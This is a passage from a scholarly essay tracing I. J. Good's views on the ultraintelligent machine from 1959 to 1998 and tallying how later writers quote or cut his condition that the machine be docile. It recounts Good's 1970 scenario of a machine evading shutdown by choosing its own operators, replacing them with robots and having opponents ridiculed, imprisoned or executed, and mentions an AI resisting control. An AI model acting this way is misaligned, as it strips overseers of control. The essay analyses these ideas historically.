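But this definition covers a single machine, and the explosion involves a series. Good doesn't say how people could check that each machine had passed the aim on to the next. He also suggests that a machine could reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, much as a child enjoys understanding things. Such a machine would have at least one motive besides serving people.

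Serving people might also be the wrong aim. Muehlhauser's timeline includes *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson about robots whose rule is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They follow it by interfering in every part of people's lives and lobotomising anyone who resists. Good's phrase "serving human beings" would not exclude these robots.

In the 1962 essay, Good instead describes machines that are "properly 'motivated'", a phrase that leaves open what the motive should be. He thought such machines could give useful political and economic advice. People would need that advice because the machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease and unemployment by designing cheap robots.

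Good puts "motivated" in quotation marks because he expects the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain can't have motives. He replies that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain. The missile example shows that only the behaviour matters for his purposes.

Barrat's version of Good's 1962 sentence about political advice begins "Such machines . . . could even make useful political and economic suggestions", omitting the words "properly 'motivated'". He marks the cut, but readers can't tell that it removed a condition, which is what Barrat complains other writers do to Good's 1965 sentence. In the next paragraph he says that he had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, and that Good later had a "surprising change of heart". The change is less surprising given that Good had already set a condition in 1962.

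Good doesn't explain who "us" is in the docility clause, but the essay helps here too. In 1962 he wanted there to be, sooner or later, a single oracle under the United Nations, so "us" may well have meant mankind acting through some such body, rather than whichever company or government built the machine. A great deal would depend on that body keeping control, because Good thought the main machines would probably do the cheap robots' thinking. Anyone who lost control of those machines would then lose the robots too, even though people were supposed to give the robots their orders.

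### An explosion in science, by 1978

"Unquestionably" also goes back to 1962, when Good used it for a more modest claim. He wrote that there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than any science had developed before. Science could meet that definition by developing at a very high but steady speed. In 1965 Good predicted an explosion of intelligence itself and again used "unquestionably", although the new claim was harder to justify.

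Good's guess of 1978 in the 1962 essay repeats one from the lecture he gave in December 1958. He guessed then that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within the next century. That puts the middle of his estimate at December 1978 and the full range from about April 1972 to the end of 1988. In the essay he left out the range.

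IEEE Computer Society also quotes Good as speculating in 1962 that by 1978 components would pulse 10¹⁰ times a second, and that a million of them might be enough to model the cerebral cortex. In the lecture he had assumed that a neuron takes about a millisecond to operate. Each component would then be ten million times as fast as a neuron, and a million of them could do the work of 10¹³ neurons, about a thousand times the 10¹⁰ that he gave the cortex in the 1962 essay. On these figures the components would be fast enough, but people would still have to know how to organise them, which Good tried to explain with the theory of the brain in his 1965 paper.

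### Why people couldn't just switch it off

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he now stressed its dangers as well as its promise and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good argued that even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad" that people should start thinking about it. Muehlhauser supplied the word "soon", in brackets, in place of Good's own wording. Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards".

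Good's 1965 argument for funding the machine worked only if the machine's value was positive. His 1970 argument for discussing safeguards doesn't have this weakness, because doing so makes sense whether the machine's repercussions are good or bad.

Some people had suggested keeping the machine from taking over by being ready to cut off its power. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explains how the machine might prevent this. It could recommend its own operators and good pay for them, choosing older men, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed.

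In 1970 Good describes a machine that escapes control by telling people what to do. It begins by giving advice. Nobody would have much reason to object to well-paid operators, and by the time the machine replaced them with robots, the people who might have switched it off would have gone. This raises a difficulty for the 1965 docility clause, in which people rely on the machine to tell them how to control it.

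In 1970 Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", "if possible, just as we should with politicians". He had also put the word in quotation marks in 1962, when he wrote that the machines would have proper motivation if all went well. Now people had to keep watching for it and might not be able to see it. The comparison with politicians is apt because they too can use their position to make themselves harder to remove.

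This passage also weakens Vinge's complaint that Good didn't pursue the most disturbing consequences of his idea, because Good had pursued some of them in print twenty-three years before Vinge's essay.

Good had even considered human extinction. Muehlhauser quotes a passage in which machines take over and people become "redundant and ultimately extinct". The society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines can't be conscious, no one would be there to find it interesting. Good calls this a "zombie world" and gives it a utility of zero. He thinks many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had negative utility, so a zombie world would be preferable to them.

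A happy human society would presumably have a positive utility and be better than either, so Good doesn't conclude that extinction would be welcome. But the passage helps explain how he could doubt in 1965 whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. If the machines replaced a human society with a zombie world, the change would be a loss if the society had been happy and a gain if it had been miserable.

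In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, combined Good's hope and fear in one sentence, writing that the survival of man "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and "render the human race redundant". Both halves echo Good's 1965 paper. The first adds a "may" that is not in Good's opening sentence, and the second is a worry that most people who quote Good never mention.

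### Asking the machine about ethics

Muehlhauser also quotes a passage on ethical machines that Good published in 1982, though he leaves the work out of his reference list. Good asks whether people must solve the problems of philosophy before they can design "an adequate ethical machine". He says those problems are "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years. He doesn't rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them.

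Like the docility clause, this plan relies on the machine for the answer, but the question is harder. Engineers could at least test a proposed method of control by seeing whether the machine stopped when they told it to, whereas people who had disagreed about ethics for 2,500 years would have no agreed way to tell whether the machine's answer was right. The plan also seems to reverse the order Good gave in 1959, in which people had to give the machines the right aim before anything else.

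The two can be reconciled if a machine needs less philosophy to be helpful than to be fully ethical. People might be able to give it the aim of answering honestly and then ask it what else it should value. Good doesn't propose or endorse this in the quoted passage. But waiting for philosophers to finish would be hard to reconcile with the "early construction" he wanted in 1965.

### "Survival" and "extinction"

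In 1998 Good received the Computer Pioneer Award, and the organisers asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, he playfully wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat heard about it from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend, who remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave Barrat a copy with some other papers.

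In the note, Good suspects that "survival" in the opening sentence should be "extinction". Taken literally, "depends on" would then make the machine necessary for extinction, just as it had been necessary for survival, which is odd because other things could kill everybody. Good presumably meant that building the machine will *lead to* extinction, and was enjoying how much he could change by replacing one word. The word "suspects" also shows that he wasn't certain.

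His reason is that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He adds that "we are lemmings", alluding to the popular story that lemmings follow one another over cliffs. The comparison can hold even if nobody wants the result, since each country might prefer that nobody built the machine and still build it for fear that another country would.

Good had once been much more hopeful about international rivalry. In 1962 he thought an American machine and a Russian one would probably join together, and that this might lead to world government. In 1970 he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation. By 1998 he thought competition between countries made a takeover unavoidable, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed.

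The note then quotes the 1965 line about man constructing "the deus ex machina in his own image". Good had also said in 1962 that sensible machines with impressive boxes would at last give people "an effective deus ex machina". The phrase suggests a rescue in both the 1962 and 1965 texts. In the note, where it follows the remark about lemmings, it sounds more like a threat, perhaps because a machine in man's image might be as competitive as its makers.

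Readers know this passage mainly through Barrat, whose quotation has an ellipsis near the beginning. Other sources confirm the occasion but not the words. The IEEE Computer Society lists Good as a 1998 recipient of the award. Its longer biography of him doesn't include the passage, but most of that text dates from 1995, before he wrote the note. Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* quotes from excerpts of his 1998 acceptance speech, which it traces to a site about the Atlas Computer Laboratory, where he had worked. The quoted parts are about brains and chess, including his letters to Turing in 1948, and mention neither extinction nor lemmings. They are also in the first person, so they may come from a different text.

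There is no particular reason to doubt Barrat. The note quotes the 1965 paper accurately, and Pendleton remembered the change of mind before she found the note. But Barrat got both the recollection and the note from Pendleton, so they are not independent evidence. Anyone who relies on the exact wording should cite Barrat as the source.

### The three-page reprint

Virginia Tech issued its reprint seven years after the note, and the six-sentence abstract in its record still has "survival" in the first sentence. The other five cover, in order, the need to understand the brain, the subassembly theory, the prediction that the first machine will contain vast artificial neural circuitry, the claim that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, and the deus ex machina. All six match the introduction to the 1965 paper, so whoever prepared the abstract seems to have copied the beginning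 of the paper instead of summarising it.

The abstract mentions machines designing machines, but not an intelligence explosion or any condition about docility. The reprint itself may still include both. The record gives its length as three pages but doesn't specify which three. The quoted paragraph is on the third page of the original, so a reprint of the first three pages would contain all of it, including the docility clause. It could not contain the theory of the brain announced in the abstract as coming "in the following pages", because most of that theory appears much later in the original.

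Good's part in the reprint is unknown. The record lists him as the author and lists no editor. He was eighty-eight and retired, and Pendleton had looked after his paperwork for many years, so somebody else may have prepared it, with or without his help. The abstract includes both sentences he quoted in the 1998 note, but this is weak evidence that he chose the text, because they are the first and last sentences of the passage and anyone who copied the whole passage would have included them.

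Even if Good approved the reprint, that would not show he had gone back to "survival". According to the record, the text comes from a 1965 volume, and authors don't normally revise a text for reprinting just because they have changed their minds.

### What changed and what didn't

| Year | What the machines do | Condition | Outcome Good describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Design better machines and cause an "explosion" | People give them the aim of serving human beings | Utopia or extermination |
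| 1962 | Cause an explosive development in science | They are "properly 'motivated'" | Useful advice and perhaps world government |
| 1965 | Cause an intelligence explosion | The first machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it | A good chance of surviving, though the machine's value might be negative |
| 1970 | Might take over by choosing their own operators | People watch the machines' "motivation", if possible | "Good or bad" |
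| 1982 | Might solve the problems of philosophy | People may not need to settle ethics first | Left open |
| 1998 | Take over | None in the passage Barrat quotes | Probably extinction |

Good's 1959, 1962 and 1965 versions of the claim all include the explosion and a condition on the machines' aims, and he was still worried about their aims in 1970. He mentioned utopia and extermination together in 1959, was most optimistic in 1962, and had become more worried by 1970, so his opinion of the likely outcome did not decline steadily.

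Barrat calls the 1998 note a "late-in-the-game U-turn". This is fair if it refers to the opening sentence, whose meaning Good reversed. But he had known for forty years that the machines might kill everyone. By 1998 he seems to have lost hope that people could prevent it. In the earlier texts people might still give the machines a good aim, or at least monitor their motives, whereas in the note competition leaves people no choice.

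Treating "extinction" as what Good meant in 1965 would be a mistake, because he wrote that he "now" suspected it and contrasted this with his words during the Cold War. If he had already expected extinction in 1965, he would have had no reason to value the machine at a megakeynes or to argue that even a tiny chance of success would justify paying for it. A writer who wants evidence that Good saw the danger before 1965 can quote the 1959 lecture, where he names extermination as one of two possible outcomes.

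## How often each part is left out

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat first quotes Good's paragraph only as far as "need ever make", where he prints three dots. He then complains that two important ideas, the opening sentence and the docility clause, "almost always get left out", and he restores the docility clause by printing the whole "last invention" sentence.

While correcting other people's omissions, Barrat calls this the last sentence of the paragraph, but Good's two sentences on science fiction come after it. Barrat leaves them out without marking the omission. He may have worked from a copy that ended with the docility clause, as many copies do, though he also quotes a passage from the next page of Good's paper.

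He complains that both ideas are "almost always" missing, but in the next few lines he calls the docility clause only "frequently omitted". If half of all writers dropped the clause, only the second claim would be true.

### Twenty quotations

Many of the quotations in the table below came from web searches for phrases in Good's paper, including the docility clause and the opening sentence. Because such searches favour quotations that contain those phrases, the sample is not random and probably overstates how often both passages are quoted. It also includes few quotations from printed books and none from essays by AI companies.

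Several of the twenty have not come up earlier in this report. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says that Good's paper contains "the paragraph" but prints only the first two and a half of the paragraph's five sentences. François Chollet, an AI researcher, quotes three full sentences at the start of his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in part. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the same three sentences but attributes them to "Irvin" Good. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes only the definition.

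The other three date from 2026. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, quotes eight words of the "last invention" claim in an essay that the Taipei Times (2026) printed in March. *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026), on the hardware enthusiasts' website Hackaday, quotes the opening sentence but not the paragraph. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), by the blogger jefftk, quotes both.

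Each row covers only the place where a writer introduces Good, and a long work may quote him again. "Not reached" means the writer didn't quote the "last invention" claim on page 33, so there was no condition to cut. The last column ignores Good's bracketed references.

| Year | Source | Opening sentence | Docility clause | Science-fiction sentences | Concluding forecast | Cuts marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
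| 1993 | Vinge | No | Yes | No | In part | Gap marked, ending not |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2010 | Chalmers | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2013 | Barrat | Yes | Yes, at the second attempt | No | No | Yes |
| 2014 | Bostrom | No | Yes | No | No | No cut |
| 2015 | Connolly and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No cut |
| 2017 | Tegmark | No | Yes | No | No | No cut |
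| 2017 | Chollet | No | Yes | No | No | No cut |
| 2023 | Wikipedia | No | Yes | Yes | No | No cut |
| 2025 | *Some things to know* | No | Not reached | No | No | No cut |
| 2025 | *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | No | Yes | No | No | No cut |
| 2026 | Frey | No | No | No | No | Visibly a fragment |
| 2026 | Hackaday | Yes | Not reached | No | No | No cut |
| 2026 | jefftk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No cut |
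| Undated | MIRI | No | No | No | No | No |
| Undated | History of Information | No | No | No | No | No |
| Undated | organism.earth | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Undated | flyingpenguin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No cut |
| Undated | Boys Who Cried AI | No | Not reached | No | In part | No |

The table excludes Awret's *Introduction* and the Notre Dame slides because both very probably copy Chalmers, and including them would count his cut three times.

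Five of the twenty include the opening sentence and ten include the docility clause. Three include the sentences on science fiction, three include at least part of the concluding forecast, and none includes all four parts.

Sixteen of the quotations continue past the point where Good put his bracketed references. flyingpenguin prints the references, and jefftk replaces them with an ellipsis. The other fourteen quotations omit them without marking the cut, including Barrat's, although he marks his cut at the end of the same quotation.

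### Testing Barrat's claim

Four of the twenty can't help to test what Barrat says about the docility clause. His own quotation is no evidence of what other people do, and three more never reach the "last invention" claim. That leaves sixteen:

| | Docility clause kept | Docility clause cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence included | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Opening sentence left out | 7 | 6 | 13 |
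| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Thirteen of the sixteen (81%) leave out the opening sentence, and seven (44%) cut the docility clause. In this sample, the clause can fairly be called "frequently omitted", but not "almost always" omitted.

The searches could have distorted the result. Suppose that they were *k* times as likely to find a quotation containing a particular passage as one without it. If the sample has *n* quotations with the passage and *m* without, the best estimate of the true share that omit it is

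*km* / (*km* + *n*).

Barrat doesn't put a number on "almost always", but 90% seems a reasonable minimum. For the opening sentence, *m* is 13 and *n* is 3, so the estimate reaches 90% when *k* is about 2. Searching for the opening sentence itself could easily introduce that much bias. For the docility clause, *m* is 7 and *n* is 9, so *k* would have to be nearly 12. A bias that large is hard to believe, because the searches also used phrases that the full and shortened versions share.

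Barrat may have meant only that a typical quotation lacks at least one of the two ideas. If so, he was nearly right, since fourteen of the sixteen do. The exceptions are by flyingpenguin and jefftk, who had both gone back to Good's paper.

jefftk's experience also supports Barrat on the opening sentence. He says of Good's paper that he has "only ever seen it cited for a single paragraph", and that paragraph doesn't include the opening sentence. Hackaday instead presents the opening sentence as Good's "bold thesis" and leaves the paragraph out. Its readers learn that machines might design smarter machines, that a machine might be afraid of being replaced, that dismantling a sentient machine would raise ethical questions, and what Good expected of large computers by 1980. They don't learn that he thought about keeping the first ultraintelligent machine under control.

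The dates suggest that Barrat's complaint about the docility clause may have been more accurate when he made it. Of the four quotations in the test from 2013 or earlier, only Vinge's keeps the clause. Of the eight later ones, all but Frey's keep it. If the date made no difference, the early group would by chance include at most one quotation with the clause about one time in fifteen.

That calculation leaves out the four undated quotations, three of which cut the clause. If all four appeared after 2013, eight of the twelve later quotations would keep the clause, and chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. MIRI's FAQ could date from the earlier period, which would strengthen the pattern again. There is some reason to suspect a change, but the quotations are too few, and were not randomly sampled, to support much confidence in it.

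If the change is real, Bostrom may have contributed to it. His 2014 book was widely read and includes the clause, so later writers who took the passage from him would have kept it. People also paid more attention to the control of advanced machines after 2014, which gave writers another reason to include the clause.

### Explaining, promising, warning and disputing

The sixteen quotations only partly fit the idea that writers quote the docility clause when it suits their purpose, including it to warn people about advanced machines and omitting it to promise benefits.

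The quotations by Vinge, Connolly and colleagues, Wikipedia and jefftk lead directly to a danger, and all four keep the clause. Kurzweil, who looks forward to the Singularity, cuts it. But he is the only clear case of a writer promising benefits, so the sample is too small to show whether optimists usually cut it.

Seven writers quote Good mainly to explain the intelligence explosion or the wider idea of a singularity. Chalmers, Yudkowsky, MIRI and History of Information cut the clause, while Bostrom, Tegmark and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* keep it. Someone else might count Bostrom and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* as warnings, since Bostrom's book as a whole is a warning and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* goes on to argue that even a very unlikely singularity is worth discussing because of its enormous impact. In that case, all of the warnings would keep the clause, but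 only one of the five remaining explanations, Tegmark's, would.

Yudkowsky is hard to place if writers are sorted by their general outlook. He cuts Good's condition on the first page of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, although he has spent much of his career on the problem it describes. In a footnote to the same paper, he says that whether a powerful AI is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, which might in turn depend on whether its programmers had solved the problem of "Friendly AI", his term for building a machine with the right goals.

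His subject explains this better than his outlook does. He is writing about the returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence, and he compares an AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The important number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces through fission. When *k* is above 1, each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, which doubled its output about every two minutes, and he shut it down after twenty-eight minutes.

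Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for machine intelligence. If the return on each improvement is below 1, the next improvement is smaller and progress dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If it is far above 1, the result is the kind of explosion Good described. None of this depends on whether the machine is docile, and Yudkowsky sets aside the question of its preferences to study its growth.

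He doesn't keep the two subjects apart for long, though. On page 7 he points out that uranium bricks won't try to "shove the rod back out" when someone inserts a control rod, whereas an AI might, depending on its preferences, find a way round whatever was holding it back. That is very close to the worry behind the docility clause, and quoting the full sentence on page 1 would have prepared readers for it.

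Similarly, MIRI exists because its members are worried about such machines, but its FAQ quotes Good to answer the question "What is the intelligence explosion?" In both cases, a reader could predict the cut from the writer's immediate task but not from the writer's beliefs.

The copy a writer used may matter as much as either. If the FAQ's text came from Chalmers, as its punctuation suggests, then whoever wrote the FAQ made no decision about the clause. The same could be true of some writers who kept it. A count of quotations therefore partly reflects which versions people copied.

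### Sceptics

Two of the quotations come from writers who dispute what Good said, and they treat the clause differently. Chollet thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible, yet he quotes Good's full sentence about control. The clause is useful to him because he goes on to describe how the idea became a fear of "the accidental end of the human race", and the full sentence lets his readers see that worry about control was part of the idea from early on. He also cites a 2015 email survey of AI researchers in which 29% called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely and another 21% thought it a serious possibility.

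Frey attacks the "last invention" claim and quotes it without its condition. He argues that invention is only as strong as its weakest link. An AI might speed up early medical research, but nobody would benefit if it couldn't get a drug through clinical trials, manufacture it at scale or win regulatory approval. He adds that much practical knowledge isn't written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had to visit Henry Ford's factories to learn how he organised production, because they couldn't learn it from a blueprint.

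A docile machine would face these obstacles too, so the missing clause does not affect this part of Frey's argument. It does affect his claim that the "last invention" statement could be true only if people had nothing left to contribute, even as "partners or supervisors" to the machines. Here Frey is arguing against a stronger claim than Good's. Good thought people would no longer need to invent things, provided they could keep the machine under control. Controlling it is a kind of supervision, and people might have a great deal of it to do.

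Frey also mentions a weakness in programs that play the board game go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. Frey takes this as evidence that people and machines will continue to do better together. His point is reasonable for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do any cognitive task. But Good defines an ultraintelligent machine more strictly, as one that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and a machine with a weakness that an amateur could exploit would not meet that definition.

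The table counts Frey's essay once, although several newspapers printed it. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the first such machine would "therefore" be the last invention, and El País' Spanish version, *¿El último invento del ser humano?* (2026), uses the equivalent "por tanto". Both keep the sense of Good's "Thus". The Taipei Times version instead has Good "adding" the claim to what he has said about the explosion, which turns his conclusion into a further remark. All three versions omit the condition, and a reader who saw all three might easily think that three writers had independently quoted Good that way.

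### A paraphrase and some words that aren't there

Paraphrases can also omit the condition. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports Good's view that people would never need to invent anything else once they had built an ultraintelligent machine. It keeps the word "need" but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. Given its title, the paper seems to have good reason to mention docility, so it is another exception to the idea that people who worry about machines keep the clause. Style guides can't prevent this omission, because nobody expects an ellipsis in a paraphrase.

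*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that Good's runaway process would end in intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects", and cites page 33 of his paper for those words, but they are not in the quoted paragraph. The closest wording there is "far surpass all the intellectual activities" and "left far behind". The phrase could be a writer's summary that was later put in quotation marks. It gives the right general idea, but Good was describing what would follow if a machine surpassed everyone, and he did not say how far the process would go.

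The same paper argues that by November 2025 there had been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. Leaving out his definition makes this look like stronger evidence against him than it is. Nobody had built a machine that met the definition, so his argument had not been tested. A sceptic would do better to quote his concluding forecast, which few people quote and which did not come true by its deadline.

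### Keeping the clause and missing the point

jefftk, who opposes the race to build such machines, quotes Good's sentence in full, including the docility clause. He wrote his post the day after a protest in favour of regulating AI. Soon after the quotation, he says that making our "last invention" relinquishes our influence over the future. That might well be true of a machine nobody could control, but Good's sentence calls the machine the last invention people need only if they can control it. The phrase "last invention" sounds ominous enough that a reader can overlook this condition even when it is quoted.

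jefftk reads the opening sentence more carefully, and thinks Good was worried that people would kill themselves off without the machine. He says the sentence "reads very differently now". For someone who had known only the paragraph, and who fears that the machine itself will kill everyone, it is a surprise to find Good recommending its early construction.

Barrat's correction has had mixed success. A 2017 course page at Roanoke College takes its quotations of Good from *Our Final Invention*. It includes the opening sentence, but it quotes the "last invention" claim in Barrat's first, shortened version, not the one he restored. The page keeps the dots, outside the closing quotation mark. It also includes Barrat's remark that the machine "will have to tell us itself" how to control it. Students therefore learn about the condition from Barrat, but would have no reason to think that Good had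 put it in the sentence they had just read.

The page also credits Barrat with other people's words. One passage is from Good's 1998 note, where he suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". Good wrote about himself in the third person, so a reader could easily take the note for Barrat's description of him. Another is Vinge's complaint that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Both mistakes could come from copying sentences accurately from Barrat's book without checking whom he was quoting.

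### The publisher's summary

People who look up Good's paper online may see none of these passages, because the publisher's website has a six-sentence summary instead. The Longterm Wiki's copy of that page gives it the heading "Publisher Summary", which suggests that Good didn't write it. Stafforini calls the same text an abstract, which normally implies the author's approval. organism.earth prints it without a label on its page for the paper, so a visitor could mistake it for the beginning of the paper.

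The summary stays close to Good's words. Its first two sentences follow the quoted paragraph through the definition and the design premise to the claim that the machine could design even better machines. The summary stops there, at Good's semicolon, and leaves out the explosion, which comes immediately after it.

The third sentence, on the need to understand the human brain or human thought, comes from the second paragraph of Good's introduction, preceded only by the opening sentence about survival. The summariser therefore stopped just before one of the paper's two most striking claims and started just after the other. The spelling "ultra-intelligent" might come from the line break in the opening sentence, though many people would hyphenate the word anyway.

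The summary on organism.earth is hard to fault as a description of the whole paper, since it gives the section on the machine and its value more than its share of space. It leaves out Good's claims about survival and the explosion, possibly because the summariser was in a hurry or thought the speculation less respectable than the neuroscience. Visitors who want those claims have to go from the paper's page to the separate page of quotations, where the docility clause is missing.
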